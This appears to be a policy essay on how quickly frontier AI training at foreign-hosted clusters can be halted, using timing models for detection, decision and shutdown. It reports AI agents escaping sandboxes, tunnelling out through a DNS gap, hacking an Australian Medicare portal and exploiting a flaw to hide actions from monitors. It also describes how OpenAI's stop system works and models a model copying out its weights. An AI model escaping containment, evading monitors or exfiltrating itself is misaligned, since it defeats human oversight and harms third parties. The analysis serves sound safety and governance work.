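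OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety rules. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run on hold.

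The second incident began on September 20. An agent, a model that uses tools to act on its own, was searching for information in a training exercise. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. A person confirmed the alarm three minutes after it went off, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese account of OpenAI's reports, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The manual stop came two and a half hours later. The automatic shutdown had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

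OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and all tool use by its most capable models until October 1. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company abandoned the run that had gone wrong and planned a new one. It also closed the gap in two independent places and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environment. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool much of the web relies on (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

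OpenAI ordered the pause itself, and its own staff carried it out. No foreign government had a say, and no host was left with chips or model weights. This is the easiest kind of halt, yet stopping the one run still took two hours and 48 minutes from the start of the alarm period. The pause is very weak evidence of what would happen with a reluctant operator or a hostile host.

The pause does show that a company will give up 11 days of its most valuable work without a government order. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants evidence of safe behavior during training, and will stop a run or delay a release without it.

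### What happens in the 35 seconds

The fast stop is one of the safety measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. A companion page, *Control Room*, describes a central system that tracks models running across the company's research machines and can stop any of them.

It acts on the inference software, which runs the model, so a researcher's own program doesn't need a stop function. The software checks whether it still has permission to run the model, then stores the answer briefly before checking again. That storage causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models also stop producing output.

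In effect, each frontier research job runs on a permit that lasts about half a minute. Suppose OpenAI connected a cluster in Abu Dhabi to this system and G42 then cut the cables. The models there should stop almost at once, because the software could no longer get permission. To restart them, G42's engineers would need to replace that software and have readable weights. While the cables were intact, the distance from California would delay a halt order by only a fraction of a second.

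Blocking a model's output would soon leave reinforcement learning without material, because that training uses the model's own attempts at problems. It would not obviously stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because the chips adjust the weights without the model having to write anything. To stop pretraining, OpenAI might have to use its ordinary logins.

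The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody decides to intervene. In September, Control Room could have saved nearly all of the last two and a half hours, but none of the first 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes depend on monitors that a capable model might evade. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

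### How Australia found out

In the Australian case, nobody noticed anything for weeks. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

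Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
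| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an address meant for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

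The first 54 days are easier to forgive than the next 29. OpenAI discovered the breach only by going back through billions of agent runs, and it couldn't have reported it before then. But it then knew about the breach for four weeks without reporting it. The agency's own nine days were also slow for a government that might one day need to react to something worse.

Reporting laws would have helped only a little. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet the law's narrow definition. If a 15-day limit had applied and covered foreign victims, Australia would have heard about the breach by August 27, two weeks sooner than it did but still 69 days after it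 happened.

Washington has no special insight into these systems either. In late September, according to Condon, OpenAI was still reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes, and that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A government that plans to order a halt therefore relies on the company to find the problem and admit it.

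### The timing condition

The following condition puts these delays together. Let:

- *D* be the time to detect the danger;
- *C* be the time to decide what to do;
- *E* be the time the chosen lever needs to take effect;
- *H* be the time until serious harm;
- *S* be the time the host needs to take the site, meaning to run it without the operator.

A lever works if *D* + *C* + *E* is less than both *H* and *S*.

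The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) divides an emergency response in much the same way, into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Most arguments about American leverage concern only *E*. *E* is 35 seconds for an operator's own stop, a day for keys that expire after 24 hours, up to three weeks for the staff withdrawals of 2022, and years for a refusal to supply spare parts.

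*S* may start later than the other times. If the UAE first hears of the matter when OpenAI receives the order, only *E* has to be shorter than *S*. If the UAE has been preparing since the danger began, the whole sum has to be shorter than *S*. A lever that still works after the host has taken the site, such as an expiring key, only has to be faster than *H*.

The numbers below are assumptions for three different crises. Some come from the cases above, and readers can replace the others with their own.

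| | Model out of control | Secret acceleration of research | Political dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (*D*) | 18 minutes | 83 days | None needed |
| Decide (*C*) | At once, or 7 hours if Washington decides | 90 days | 180 days |
| Take effect (*E*) | 35 seconds | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 19 minutes, or just over 7 hours | 174 days | 181 days |
| Serious harm (*H*) | 4.4 hours | 270 days | 365 days |
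| Host takes the site (*S*) | The host helps | 120 days | 120 days |

### A model that copies itself out within hours

Suppose a model with one trillion parameters escapes its restrictions on a cluster and starts sending its weights to an outside machine. The serious harm occurs when the copy is complete, because shutting the model down at the original site would no longer stop it. The weights take up 2 terabytes, so the time available to stop the transfer depends on the speed of the connection.

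| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the weights | Response as slow as September's (2 hours 48 minutes) | Halt ordered at the first human check (19 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | In time | In time |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Too late | In time |
| 100 gigabits a second | Under 3 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The agent in September had a far slower connection than these. Even if its DNS gap carried a megabit a second, a generous assumption, the copy would have taken 185 days. An escaping model would also need somewhere with enough chips to run. But the table shows why OpenAI's new stop is useful in a middle range of emergencies, and why limiting outgoing data may help more than a faster alarm or a faster stop.

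If OpenAI waited for an order, it would miss the deadline even on the slowest of these lines. Suppose it took an hour to reach the right official at the Commerce Department and the government then decided in six hours, which would be very fast for any government. The copy would have left nearly three hours before the decision. The operator therefore has to be free to stop without an order and explain afterward.

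Nobody has a good plan for what to do after a copy gets out. Michael Vermeer (2025), in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts: disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. The first two would do enormous collateral damage, and none of the three is likely to work.

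In a crisis of this kind, the location of computing power is mostly secondary. OpenAI could stop the model in Abu Dhabi as quickly as in Texas, and the UAE would have no reason to interfere. Location would matter more if the model had tampered with the means of stopping it. In July the escaped models broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face. If a model broke into the system that carries halt orders, OpenAI would need someone at the site.

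### The host's hand on the power switch

At Stargate UAE, that person would probably be a G42 technician. G42 could shut off the electricity within minutes, without needing a password or waiting for anyone in Washington. It would also have to stop any backup batteries and generators. OpenAI would lose the work since its last checkpoint, which is a small loss.

The host's possession of the hardware therefore helps Washington whenever the host agrees that there is an emergency. The UAE has a strong motive to agree, because a model out of control in Abu Dhabi might well attack Emirati networks first.

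The technician would still have to be told about the emergency. Australia could do nothing about an agent it had never heard of, and neither could G42 if OpenAI alerted only its own staff in San Francisco. The two companies could name a person on site at all hours who may cut the power when OpenAI calls, and practice the call. OpenAI would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this, because G42 can already cut the power in a quarrel over rent or chips.

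A host government could also act when Washington refuses to. In September, after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop. If the American government declined to halt a run that looked dangerous, the Emirati government could lawfully halt it on its own territory, much as Saudi Arabia grounded an American military mission in May.

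People who fear reckless American training more than foreign leverage might count that as a point in favor of building abroad. It is a modest point, because Emirati funds may own part of the company, the Emirati government wants the prestige of hosting it, and OpenAI could restart from a checkpoint in another country within days.

### A secret acceleration over months

In the second crisis, which sets off no alarm, a company's AI systems take over much of the research on their successors. Each version speeds up work on the next, and the company tells nobody how far it has got. Researchers call a strong form of this an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the possibility of AI improving itself in this way calls for "extreme caution".

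The best-known account is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at every mental task, by that December. The 270 days in the table come from this scenario. The company in the scenario uses stronger models internally than the public sees, so outsiders are always some months behind.

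In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, modeled how fast AI would progress once it could fully automate research on AI software. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at the earlier pace would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would.

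If the 83 days that Australia waited were followed by 90 days of argument in Washington and one day for keys to expire, the order would arrive on day 174, 96 days before the scenario's endpoint. By then the company would have made about 1.4 years' worth of progress at a pace of three years of progress per year, or 4.8 years' worth at ten years per year. Progress would hardly be that even, but a halt near day 174 would leave the company with models far beyond anything its regulators had studied.

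The timing is less favorable to the US once the host's preparations are considered. The 120-day figure comes from Nexperia, whose managers in China needed roughly four months to prepare their plant to run without headquarters. If Emirati officials learned early on what OpenAI was training and began to prepare, they could be ready 54 days before the order came. Expiring keys would probably still end the training run, but OpenAI's logins would no longer keep G42 from using the chips.

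A worse problem is that Washington relies on the company for both the warning and the fastest halt. OpenAI wanted to stop in September, but in this scenario the operator has chosen to continue in secret, so Washington would have to overcome its resistance. A US court can authorize a search of an office in San Francisco, but investigators would need Emirati permission to inspect the machines in Abu Dhabi, and might not get it if the UAE was benefiting from the work. Most of the researchers would presumably still be in California, where Washington could question them, but the physical evidence would be abroad.

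The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by several years in December 2025, then moved it part of the way forward again in 2026. Those revisions mostly concern when the acceleration begins. For a halt order, the speed afterwards matters more, and the main dispute over how likely a nine-month explosion is concerns computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

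Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on spending and staff at four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, extra researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips, so an intelligence explosion was possible. Extra researchers could not do so in the other version, which accounted for how large the most important experiments have become. The data were too limited to choose between the two versions.

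The speed of the acceleration also affects the dispute over chip supplies. If it takes nine months, a refusal to sell the UAE new chips would take effect far too late to matter. If shortages of computing power stretch it to three years, the refusal would cover most of the working life of the chips already there, and the UAE would fall well behind before the three years were up. Someone who expects a slow acceleration can therefore reasonably put more faith in Washington's control of the chip supply than someone who expects a fast one.

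### A political dispute over a year

Finally, suppose the United States and China agree to a general pause on frontier training. The UAE has not signed and wants the cluster in Abu Dhabi to stay in use. Detection takes no time because the agreement is already known. Washington spends 180 days negotiating with Abu Dhabi while American companies lobby for exemptions, and only then orders OpenAI to stop. The harm comes after a year, when, say, the agreement collapses because China sees training continue.

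Washington beats that deadline by 184 days but still loses the site, because the UAE has had 181 days to do what took Nexperia's managers about 120. To keep the site on these numbers, Washington would have to decide in less than 119 days. If G42 was already running the cluster, the limit would be much lower. In 2022, Russia needed about two weeks to make it legal to keep the jets its airlines were already flying. A comparable S of 14 days would leave Washington less than 13 days to decide.

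More time thus helps the host at least as much as it helps Washington. A slow dispute also reveals Washington's intentions, since each public warning gives G42 a reason to train its own administrators and find its own software.

Slow levers are useful here in a way they aren't in the other two crises. If the UAE had received 500,000 chips a year for two years, a third year without deliveries would leave it with a million chips instead of the 1.5 million it had planned for, even if none failed. The UAE would have months to consider this, and the prospect might persuade it not to take the site.

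OpenAI could use the same months to move its checkpoints back to the US and make its keys expire sooner, but G42 might notice and guess why. It is safest to do this before there is a dispute, when it looks like ordinary maintenance.
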